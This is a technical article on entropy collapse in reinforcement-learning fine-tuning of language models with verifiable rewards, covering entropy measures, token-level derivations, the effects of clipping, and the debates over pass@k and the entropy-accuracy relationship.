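Training software can also report entropy incorrectly or not at all. In veRL's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to the library's settings, the option that calculates entropy is off by default. A bug fix in veRL (2025) addressed a function that overwrote the logits to save memory, so any entropy computed after that function ran was wrong. Recomputing the entropy of one saved response outside the trainer would catch such an error.

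### Token, response, semantic and answer entropy

Whole-response entropy measures uncertainty about the complete text. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of training with random rewards, give the chain rule that connects it to token entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t H_t\right]$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$. Whole-response entropy is therefore the average length times the average over all tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each has a whole-response entropy of 100 nats. If its responses double in length and its token average halves, the logged curve drops by half, but whole-response entropy is still 100 nats. *PrAg-PO* (2026) regards this quantity as the more faithful measure of diversity but intractable to compute. An exact value is indeed out of reach, but summing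 the token entropies of sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate.

Semantic entropy measures how much responses vary in meaning, unlike whole-response entropy, which also counts differences in wording. To calculate it, Cao and colleagues sample several responses to a prompt, group those that mean the same, add up the probabilities in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups. For mathematics, they treat responses with the same final answer as equivalent. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) instead compute the entropy from the number of responses in each group and call it answer-level entropy. Counting is safer for long responses, because a difference of 10 nats in log-probability would give one response 22,000 times the weight of another. With 32 samples, however, the count-based estimate cannot exceed log 32, or 3.47 nats.

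These quantities can disagree completely. For example, suppose three models each write 1,000-token solutions to the same problem. The first model's opening token selects one of eight equally likely methods, and that token determines the rest of the solution. Each method leads to a different answer. The second model does the same, but all eight methods lead to the same answer. The third always uses one method and gives one answer, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token.

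| Model | Token average | Whole response | Semantic, grouped by method | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight methods, eight answers | 0.002 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Eight methods, one answer | 0.002 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Synonyms only | 0.69 | 693 | 0 | 0 |

By the usual measure the first two models have collapsed, although they have all the variety that matters for solving the problem.

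Milder versions of this disagreement occur in real models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared trained models with their starting points on mathematics benchmarks, using 32 responses per question. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The two measures also ranked models differently. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B, which was trained from the same starting point (0.16 versus 0.23), but higher answer entropy (0.54 versus 0.50). This pattern held on all five benchmarks.

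Token entropy tracks variety of wording. Its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences in the responses averaged 0.88 across four of Jin and colleagues' runs. The synonym model would also score as highly diverse by the share of distinct sequences.

Answer entropy can fall because the model has learned the right answer or because it has settled on a wrong one. If a question has one right answer, answer entropy must approach zero as accuracy approaches 100%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small models and found that answer entropy dropped after RLVR at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. Answer entropy is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. Even then, it cannot measure variety among correct solutions. Measuring that variety requires grouping the correct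 responses by method.

### The minority of tokens with high entropy

The model is almost certain of the next token at most positions in a response. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems at a sampling temperature of 1. About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. The low-entropy half therefore contributes at most 0.005 nats to the average, while the top fifth contributes at least 0.134. The top fifth would supply 40% of the total even if every token in between were just below 0.672, and its true share is probably well over half.

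The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change direction. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in both correct and incorrect responses. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions "forking tokens", although *ERPO* (2026) cautions that a high-entropy token need not be a real branch in the reasoning. A test during generation partly supports the name. Lowering the sampling temperature only at the high-entropy positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the other positions, while raising it at the other positions could produce nonsense.

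Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once using gradients from all tokens and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Each cell gives the model's accuracy in per cent after training on all tokens, then after training on the top 20%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 / 34.6 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 53.7 / 54.2 |
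| 14B | 45.2 / 50.4 | 38.1 / 42.9 | 61.4 / 64.4 |
| 32B | 55.8 / 63.5 | 45.6 / 56.7 | 66.6 / 70.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens. Part of the reason is that the model can learn little from near-certain tokens. If the sampled token already has a probability of 0.999, the gradient on its logit is only 0.001 times the advantage. That explains why dropping these tokens does no harm, but not why it helped the larger models. Those runs also kept a higher entropy, and the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were 24% longer on average, so the gain may have come from longer reasoning or wider exploration. Llama-3.1-8B also did better when trained on only the top fifth, but Wang and colleagues find that result less convincing because both versions scored low on AIME.

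The uncertain positions also stayed largely the same during training. In the 14-billion-parameter run, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy for the final model were also in the top fifth for the base model, and most of the change in entropy occurred at positions that were uncertain from the start. A developer can track these changes by logging the 80th percentile of token entropy and the share of tokens below 0.01 nats alongside the average. If only the share of near-certain tokens grows, the model is becoming more certain about routine text, but if the 80th percentile falls towards zero, it is losing plausible alternatives at positions where it used to have several. For comparisons between responses, the percentile should be computed within each one, because *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* found that a cut-off at the 80th percentile of the whole batch could mark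 as few as 4.34% of the tokens in low-entropy responses as uncertain.

### Telling the three failures apart

Entropy collapse, entropy explosion and reward collapse leave different traces, though a single curve rarely identifies one.

| | Entropy collapse | Entropy explosion | Reward collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Falls to near zero and stays there | Climbs, then stays high and erratic | Can move either way |
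| Training reward | Rises, then levels off | Levels off, sometimes after a good start | Drops suddenly |
| Pass@k | Stalls or falls while pass@1 holds | Stalls with pass@1 | Falls with pass@1 |
| Groups with identical rewards | More, both all right and all wrong | No fixed pattern | More, nearly all wrong |
| Sampled responses | Near-copies of each other | Varied, and garbled in severe cases | Wrong, empty or cut off |

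Entropy can collapse without a drop in average accuracy. One of Jin and colleagues' runs used 616 similar problems and ended with an entropy of 0.024 nats, while a run on the full set of about 17,000 ended at 0.118. Average accuracy on mathematics was 45.1% for the small set and 44.1% for the full one, but pass@64 was 69.6% for the small set and 74.4% for the full one.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entropy explosion in Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with DAPO and clip-higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 while accuracy was still improving. After step 100, entropy remained high and volatile, and accuracy stopped rising. The high-entropy tokens had also become less varied, with "so" and "let" replacing "wait" and "perhaps". Jin and colleagues produced a much larger explosion by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the tokens that had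 positive advantages. Entropy ended at 2.18 nats, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary run, and average accuracy on mathematics was 17.1% instead of 21.4%.

Reward collapse is easiest to recognise from the reward itself, and it sometimes occurs while entropy is rising. If the share of responses cut off at the length limit jumps at the same time, the model may be failing because it no longer finishes its answers. Swift, a training library, logs this share as `completions/clipped_ratio`, which is easy to confuse with `clip_ratio`, the fraction of tokens whose updates the algorithm clipped.

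Clip-low and clip-high fractions should have separate curves, because Park and colleagues found that the two kinds of clipping push entropy in opposite directions. The KL divergence from the reference model is also useful, because a policy can change greatly while its entropy stays the same. For example, changing the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 leaves entropy at 0.33 nats but gives a divergence of 1.76 nats. Swift and Hugging Face's TRL log the divergence only if $\beta$ is above zero, so a run without a KL penalty needs a separate calculation on saved checkpoints. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing each token's divergence exactly over the vocabulary, an approach that also works for entropy.

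Pass@k takes the most compute to measure because it requires at least $k$ responses to every test problem. Measuring it at each saved checkpoint is usually enough.

### False alarms

A steep fall in entropy early in a run is often harmless. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that the largest reductions occurred in tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important for reasoning became more frequent. The poor responses it examined included answers in the wrong format, repetitive or garbled text, and mixed languages. Losing such responses lowers entropy and improves the model. If pass@k is still rising, there is no reason to intervene.

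Models start training with different entropies, so a low value alone does not indicate a problem. In the comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, one starting model had an entropy of 0.18 nats and another had 0.44. Values from different test sets are not comparable either. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), one trained model had a token entropy of 0.087 on one benchmark and 0.065 on another, while its answer entropy was 1.64 on the first and 4.88 on the second.

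Falling entropy does not predict falling accuracy. Jin and colleagues correlated the two during training on mathematics and found rank correlations ranging from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, with mostly weak correlations on mathematics. Short dips and spikes in entropy may come from the mix of prompts in a batch. Jin and colleagues smooth them by adding 40% of the new reading to 60% of the previous smoothed value. A sudden step that remains after smoothing is more likely to be real, unless it coincides with a change to the data, the sampling temperature, the length limit or the software.

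## Tracing why entropy falls

The entropy of a softmax distribution depends only on its logits, so we can calculate how any small update to them changes the entropy. This shows which updates lower entropy, but not why training produces so many of them. They could come from a low-temperature target, which a perfect optimiser would also reach, or from the path that actual training takes.

### Entropy change as a covariance

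Suppose an update changes the logit of each possible next token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$. To first order, which means ignoring terms in the square of the change, the softmax function gives

$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z})$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change under the policy. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $\pi(a)$ is $-\log\pi(a) - 1$. The changes in probability add up to zero, so the constant drops out:

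$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \log\pi(a)\,\Delta\pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when tokens that were already likely get the larger logit increases. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a 2025 analysis by Jiacai Liu and applied it to two algorithms. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $A(a)$ the advantage of token $a$, where advantages average to zero under the policy.

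| Algorithm | Average logit change | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ | $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\ \pi A)$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $\eta\,A(a)$ | $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\ A)$ |

The ordinary policy gradient has the extra factor $\pi(a)$ because the policy samples likely tokens more often. The natural policy gradient cancels that factor, but developers rarely use it on language models because it takes a lot of computation.

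The second formula also describes cooling. As the inverse temperature $1/\beta$ rises, the target distribution's entropy changes at the rate $-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi^*, r)$. In the four-response example, the covariance is −0.21 at the reference model, where entropy at first rises, and +0.16 at $\beta = 0.5$, where entropy is falling. Both explanations therefore predict a positive covariance during training, so observing one does not distinguish between them.

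### The effect of a single token

Using the covariance formula directly would require an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, but GRPO has advantages only for the tokens it sampled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out the effect of one sampled token. If the policy draws token $k$ and its advantage is $A$, the gradient step adds $\eta A(1-p_k)$ to that token's logit and subtracts $\eta A p_i$ from every other. The entropy then changes by

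$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big), \qquad S_i = p_i\,(H + \log p_i)$$

The entropy discriminator $S$ is positive for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of choices.

A policy that chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats, and the average of $S$ under this policy is 0.171. The third column gives the entropy change per unit step when the token is rewarded, and the last column multiplies that change by the token's probability.

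| Probability | $S$ | Entropy change if rewarded | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.312 | −0.14 | −0.0986 |
| 0.2 | −0.162 | +0.33 | +0.0665 |
| 0.1 | −0.150 | +0.32 | +0.0321 |

The first-order formula is accurate for small steps. A step of 0.1 towards the top token lowers the entropy by 0.0142 nats, and the formula predicts 0.0141. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect of rewarding it.

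The last column adds up to zero, and Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that it always does when the policy generates its own samples. Equal rewards therefore cause no first-order drift in entropy. Training reinforces likely tokens more often because the model samples them more often, but each reinforced rare token raises entropy by more than each reinforced likely token lowers it, and the two effects cancel. More frequent sampling of likely tokens, a common explanation of entropy collapse, is therefore not enough to cause a first-order fall. Entropy falls to first order only if likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. The expected change in entropy per unit step is −0.0986 if only the top token is correct and +0.0665 if only the middle token is correct.

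Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how the sign of $S$ affects entropy by removing some tokens' gradients during training. Entropy fell when they kept only tokens with positive $S$ from correct responses and rose when they kept only those with negative $S$. For wrong responses, the effects were reversed. Because they intervened on real training runs, their results are better evidence of cause than a match between two curves.

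### Evidence that advantage goes with probability

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch so that the samples always came from the current policy. They treated each whole response as one action, calculated the covariance separately for each prompt, and averaged over the batch. The covariance was large when entropy was dropping fastest, then settled at a lower level. It stayed positive throughout, as it must for entropy to keep falling.

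It was also larger on easy prompts. When a model usually solves a problem, its likely responses tend to be correct, so the reward reinforces what it would have written anyway. On hard prompts, likely responses are often wrong.

However, the comparison is only between shapes, and the measured quantity differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Cui and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length and estimated each covariance from a small group of responses.

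Other measurements are consistent with these findings. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the covariance between the advantage and a token's $S$, measured relative to its average, was mostly positive during training. Jin and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally assigned higher per-token probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was smaller, which fits the decline in covariance that Cui and colleagues saw.

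*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimated the entropy change from each token for the same model and summed the estimates. In the first 50 steps, the updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it, and entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 nats. The estimated total then approached zero as entropy levelled off.

Entropy does not always fall. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) studied runs that ended in reward collapse, and in those runs both entropy and the running total of first-order estimates rose. Suppressing the updates that raise entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that lower it made the collapse happen sooner. The first-order estimate therefore applies to both rises and falls in entropy, and its sign depends on which tokens the rewards favour.

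### Assumptions and the criticism of batch-wide covariance

The derivation makes three simplifications:

- *Every context has its own logits.* In a real network all contexts share parameters, so an update to one piece of text changes the probabilities in others. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous model of this interference.
- *The step is small.* The formula leaves out terms in the square of the step, which matter when the first-order terms cancel.
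- *The contexts stay the same.* Policy entropy is an average over the text that the model writes, and training changes that text. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a style with 0.5 nats per token and one with 0.1. If it moves to choosing the second 90% of the time, the average over responses falls from 0.30 to 0.14, although no distribution within either style has changed.

Hao and colleagues object more specifically to how Cui and colleagues select individual tokens for special treatment. For each token, Cui and colleagues measure how far its log-probability and its advantage deviate from their batch averages, then multiply the two deviations. The quantity in their theorem compares a token with the alternatives in its own context, but this one compares it with tokens from unrelated contexts, as if they were all competing for the same position.

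The error can be large. Suppose a batch has an average log-probability of −0.7 and an average advantage of zero, and two of its tokens each have an advantage of 1. The first token had a probability of 0.99, with one alternative at 0.01. The second was one of four equally likely tokens. The batch formula gives about +0.69 for the first, which suggests a large fall in entropy, and about −0.69 for the second, which suggests an equally large rise. The correct first-order changes in entropy are −0.0009 for the first and exactly zero for the second.

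Hao and colleagues compared estimates of entropy change with measured values during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The batch-wide covariance had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.05 with the measured change. Their own estimate, which uses each context's entropy, had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.42 and a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72. This estimate is an approximation that counts only the change in the sampled token's own logit, so unlike the exact expression, it doesn't average to zero when rewards are equal. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves over four fifths of the variance unexplained, and shared parameters are a likely reason.

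The criticism undermines any ranking of individual tokens by batch-wide covariance, including the claim that the highest-ranked tokens are the ones that cause the collapse. It does not affect the theorem, which takes the covariance within a context, or the check on Qwen2.5-7B, where Cui and colleagues calculated a separate covariance for each prompt.

### A colder target or the training path

| | Low-temperature target | Training path |
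|---|---|---|
| Why entropy falls | The reward outweighs the drift penalty | Updates favour answers that are already likely, and sampling adds noise |
| Correct answers with equal rewards | Keep their proportions | The likelier ones gain on the others |
| Lowest possible entropy | That of the reference model's correct answers | Zero |
| With no penalty | Many equally good optima | Selects one of them |

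Splitting whole-response entropy into parts separates the two explanations. If $m$ is the accuracy on a prompt, then

$$H = H(m) + m\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $H(m)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response is right, and the other two terms measure variety among the correct and among the wrong responses. In the four-response example, the reference model's 1.14 nats consist of 0.50, 0.11 and 0.53. A colder target removes the first and last parts as accuracy approaches 100%. It leaves $H_{\text{correct}}$ at 0.56 nats, whereas ordinary gradient ascent has reduced it to 0.13 by the time accuracy reaches 94%.

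The free-energy optimum therefore accounts for part of the entropy drop in a real run, because the model stops writing wrong and garbled responses. A drop to near zero is more than the optimum accounts for, unless the reference model's correct solutions were nearly all alike. If entropy falls while the variety of methods among correct responses holds steady, the optimum is enough to explain the drop.

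Unequal rewards are a different case. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, describes a model that can write "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. With repeated updates, the logit of "wedding" grows without limit, although the difference in reward is small. Turner blames the way the advantage is calculated, which lets updates reinforce the same kind of success repeatedly. Commenters instead blamed a constant learning rate or too little exploration. Without a KL penalty, though, always writing "wedding" is the unique optimum in this example, so the target already accounts for the collapse. With a KL coefficient of 1 and a reference model that gives both words equal probability, the target would keep "party" at 38%.

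A right-or-wrong checker instead gives every correct answer the same reward. Without a penalty, the objective then does not favor one correct answer over another, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) also proves, so the outcome depends on the training process.

### How training narrows the set of correct answers

The likelier of two tied answers can pull ahead even when the gradient is exact. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy with a separate logit for each final answer. Under continuous gradient ascent, two answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ satisfy

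$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

In the four-response example, A and B both start with an advantage of 0.8, so the log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.05), or 0.08. A's higher probability gives it a larger update, which widens its lead over B. This is consistent with there being no drift when all rewards are equal, because A and B have a positive advantage only while C and D still have some of the probability. As accuracy approaches 100%, the advantages shrink to zero and the effect weakens.

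Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the optimiser or regularisation. The natural policy gradient keeps the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1, and the optimum with a KL penalty has the same ratio. Their result applies to ordinary gradient ascent without a penalty, though that is close to how many RLVR teams train.

Sampling makes the imbalance worse. Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle in which likely answers appear more often in each batch, receive larger total updates, and then appear more often still, until rare answers drop out of the batches. With eight responses per prompt, a solution method with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 0.8%. While a method is absent, it loses probability to the correct answers that the policy did draw. Lochab and colleagues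 call this loss irreversible, although a rare answer gains a lot of probability when the policy draws it. In a run of a few hundred steps, the policy may never draw it.

They confirmed each stage in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. GRPO concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs began with equal probabilities, it still collapsed onto one at random. The simulation has no shared parameters and very few outputs, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a language model.

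*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies two biases in favour of correct responses that already have high probability. Training is more likely to raise the probability of these responses, and the increase is proportional to the starting probability. Only the first bias narrows the set of correct answers, since the second leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. For example, if A rises from 0.15 to 0.30 and B from 0.05 to 0.10, A is still three times as likely as B.

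Sampling noise can lower entropy even without a systematic preference for one token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and earn the same reward, with no baseline subtracted. Whichever token the policy draws gains probability, so the distribution becomes uneven. With a step of 0.1, entropy falls by 0.0012 nats. The effect is second-order, so halving the step cuts the fall to a quarter.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generalise the argument in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They show that an ideal update step preserves the proportions among equally rewarded responses, but noise disturbs them. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of possible updates, random updates that average to zero lower the expected entropy. The same holds if every response gets a reward of −1. Training then punishes likely responses most often, which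 tends to raise entropy, but their theory predicts occasional sharp drops that outweigh the rises. They observed such drops in an experiment.

For two tokens with separate logits, the concavity condition holds only while the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, noise in a single step can raise expected entropy. Language models are nearly certain at most positions, so the guarantee applies mainly to the minority where they are uncertain. GRPO also makes no update when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the noise has to enter through groups with differing rewards. Huang and colleagues claim only that accumulated noise contributes to collapse.

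### Clipping, reused batches and data diversity

Jin and colleagues changed one factor at a time while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy started at 0.366 nats. The table gives the entropy at the end of training.

| Change | Setting | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | 1 | 0.118 |
| | 2 | 0.023 |
| | 4 | 0.018 |
| Clipping range (default 0.8 to 1.2) | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
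| | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 |
| | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 |
| | No clipping | 0.067 |
| Tokens used | Advantage zero or above | 0.015 |
| | Advantage zero or below | 0.884 |

Changing the clipping range had a large effect on entropy, consistent with clip-high lowering it and clip-low raising it. But clipping is not the whole cause, because entropy still fell by more than 80% without it. Entropy also fell by two thirds with one update per batch, where clipping never acts.

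Extra updates on the same batch make entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already moving. It fell faster with the default clipping range and rose faster with the upper bound at 1.28. Some of this may be the effect of more training, since four updates per batch change the parameters more often than one. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* compared eight updates per batch with a single update at 2.83 times the learning rate and found very similar entropy curves. A developer can check how much clipping contributes in a particular run by switching to one update per batch, raising the learning rate, and seeing whether entropy still collapses.

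Less diverse training data also led to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues selected subsets of equal size either at random or by using a clustering algorithm to choose similar problems. The models trained on similar problems ended with lower entropy at every size except 5,031 problems. Entropy also fell as the subsets got smaller, but the model sees each problem more often in a smaller subset, so repetition could be responsible. Comparing subsets of the same size avoids that difficulty.

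### Whether positive advantages drive the fall

The last two rows of the table show that training only on tokens with positive advantages gave the lowest entropy of any run, while training only on tokens with negative advantages gave the highest. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own runs. Jin and colleagues conclude that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of entropy collapse. They reason that most sampled tokens were already likely, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalizing them spreads it out.

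That reasoning leaves out the larger effect of each rare token, which cancels the imbalance when rewards are equal. When rewards differ, rewarding the correct samples and punishing the wrong ones move the policy in the same direction on average. In the three-token example with only the top token correct, rewarding it changes entropy by −0.0986 per unit step. Punishing the other two changes it by −0.0665 and −0.0321, which also total −0.0986. The equality holds in any network, not just with separate logits, because the gradient of a response's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. It requires fresh samples and equal weight for every token.

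The positive and negative parts can differ in size. If a quarter of the responses to a prompt are correct, their advantage is three times as large in magnitude as that of the wrong responses, so the positive part moves the policy three times as far. If three quarters are correct, the negative part is larger. This could make positive advantages the main contributor to the fall in entropy on hard prompts, but it can't explain why training on negative advantages alone raised entropy from 0.366 to 0.884 nats.

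The contrast must therefore come from something other than the average first-order step. Clipping is one possible cause when a run reuses its batches. Only clip-high applies to a run with only positive advantages, and it lowers entropy, while only clip-low applies to a run with only negative advantages, and it raises entropy. Larger steps and sampling noise could also contribute. Repeating both runs with one update per batch would remove clipping's effect and show how much of the contrast remains.

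## Deciding whether low entropy is holding the run back

A collapsed entropy curve shows that a model has become certain, but not that less certainty would make it more accurate. Entropy and accuracy usually level off at about the same time, so it is easy to mistake one for the cause of the other.

### How entropy and accuracy move together

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 gradient steps. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

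One formula fitted every run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. The constants depended on the model and the training data, but three training algorithms gave the same curve.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The root mean square error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. For the final step alone, it was 0.5% in mathematics and 1.9% in programming.

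Suppose a run has an accuracy of 30% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 40% at 0.3 nats. Since $e^{0.6}$ is 1.822 and $e^{0.3}$ is 1.350, $a$ is 10/0.472, or 21.2 points, and $b$ is 40 + 21.2 × 1.350, or 68.6. The ceiling is $b - a$, or 47.4%. At 0.05 nats the curve gives 46.3%, so a run that has reached that entropy has about one point left to gain. Two readings are too few for a real forecast, since changing the second to 41% would raise the ceiling to 49.1%.

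### Correlation and cause

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A straight line through the same two points gives 35.0% at 0.45 nats, where the curve gives 35.4%. That difference is too small to measure on most validation sets, yet the line's ceiling is 50%. Over such a narrow range of entropy, many smooth functions fit about equally well, and the estimated ceiling depends on which one the developer picks.

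The relationship can also appear without any causal link if accuracy and entropy follow the same time course. Suppose the gap between accuracy and its ceiling shrinks by 1% at each step because the model is running out of things to learn from its training problems, and entropy loses 1% of its current value at each step for some other reason. Accuracy is then an exact linear function of entropy. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off will show a similar relationship when plotted against each other.

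Cui and colleagues found the curve in runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. They say it is not universal, because other teams saw different entropy patterns with other models or with responses from another policy. The curve's safest use is to forecast where a run will end if nobody intervenes.

To show that entropy affects accuracy, an experiment has to change entropy and keep the rest of the run the same. If the formula described a causal trade of entropy for accuracy, holding entropy at its starting value would also hold accuracy at its starting value. Jin and colleagues came close to this test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below 0.366 nats, its value before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the run without the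 bonus.

So a model can gain accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy. The higher final score also suggests that entropy collapse had limited the ordinary run, but this evidence comes from one model on a benchmark of 30 problems. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty also held entropy steady, but accuracy got worse. The evidence would be convincing if two unrelated methods of raising entropy produced similar gains at similar entropies, with each run repeated over several random seeds.

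### Pass@k and the base model

Average accuracy can hide a loss that appears only over many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

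The table follows one GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, tested on competition problems that it had not trained on. Both scores are in per cent.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by 0.8. Over the next 300, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

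Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fine-tuning makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explains the trained model's lower pass@k. They raised its sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this meant sampling at a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They infer that lower entropy accounts for only part of the gap.

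The experiment shows that raising the sampling temperature after training is not enough to repair the damage. It is weaker evidence about the effect of keeping entropy high during training. Two models can have the same token entropy but differ greatly in the variety of methods they use, and a higher temperature does little to bring back a method whose probability has become negligible.

### Disputes over the pass@k result

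A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a model with 1,024 attempts has many chances to guess it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO beat the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva.

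The objection is strongest for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing cannot explain it because a program has to pass a set of tests. They also read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that pass@256 falls but argues that the fall doesn't rule out new abilities. Suppose one in eight responses to a problem is correct. Pass@256 is then already within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise it. The training can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions, which may leave it unable to solve some other problems.

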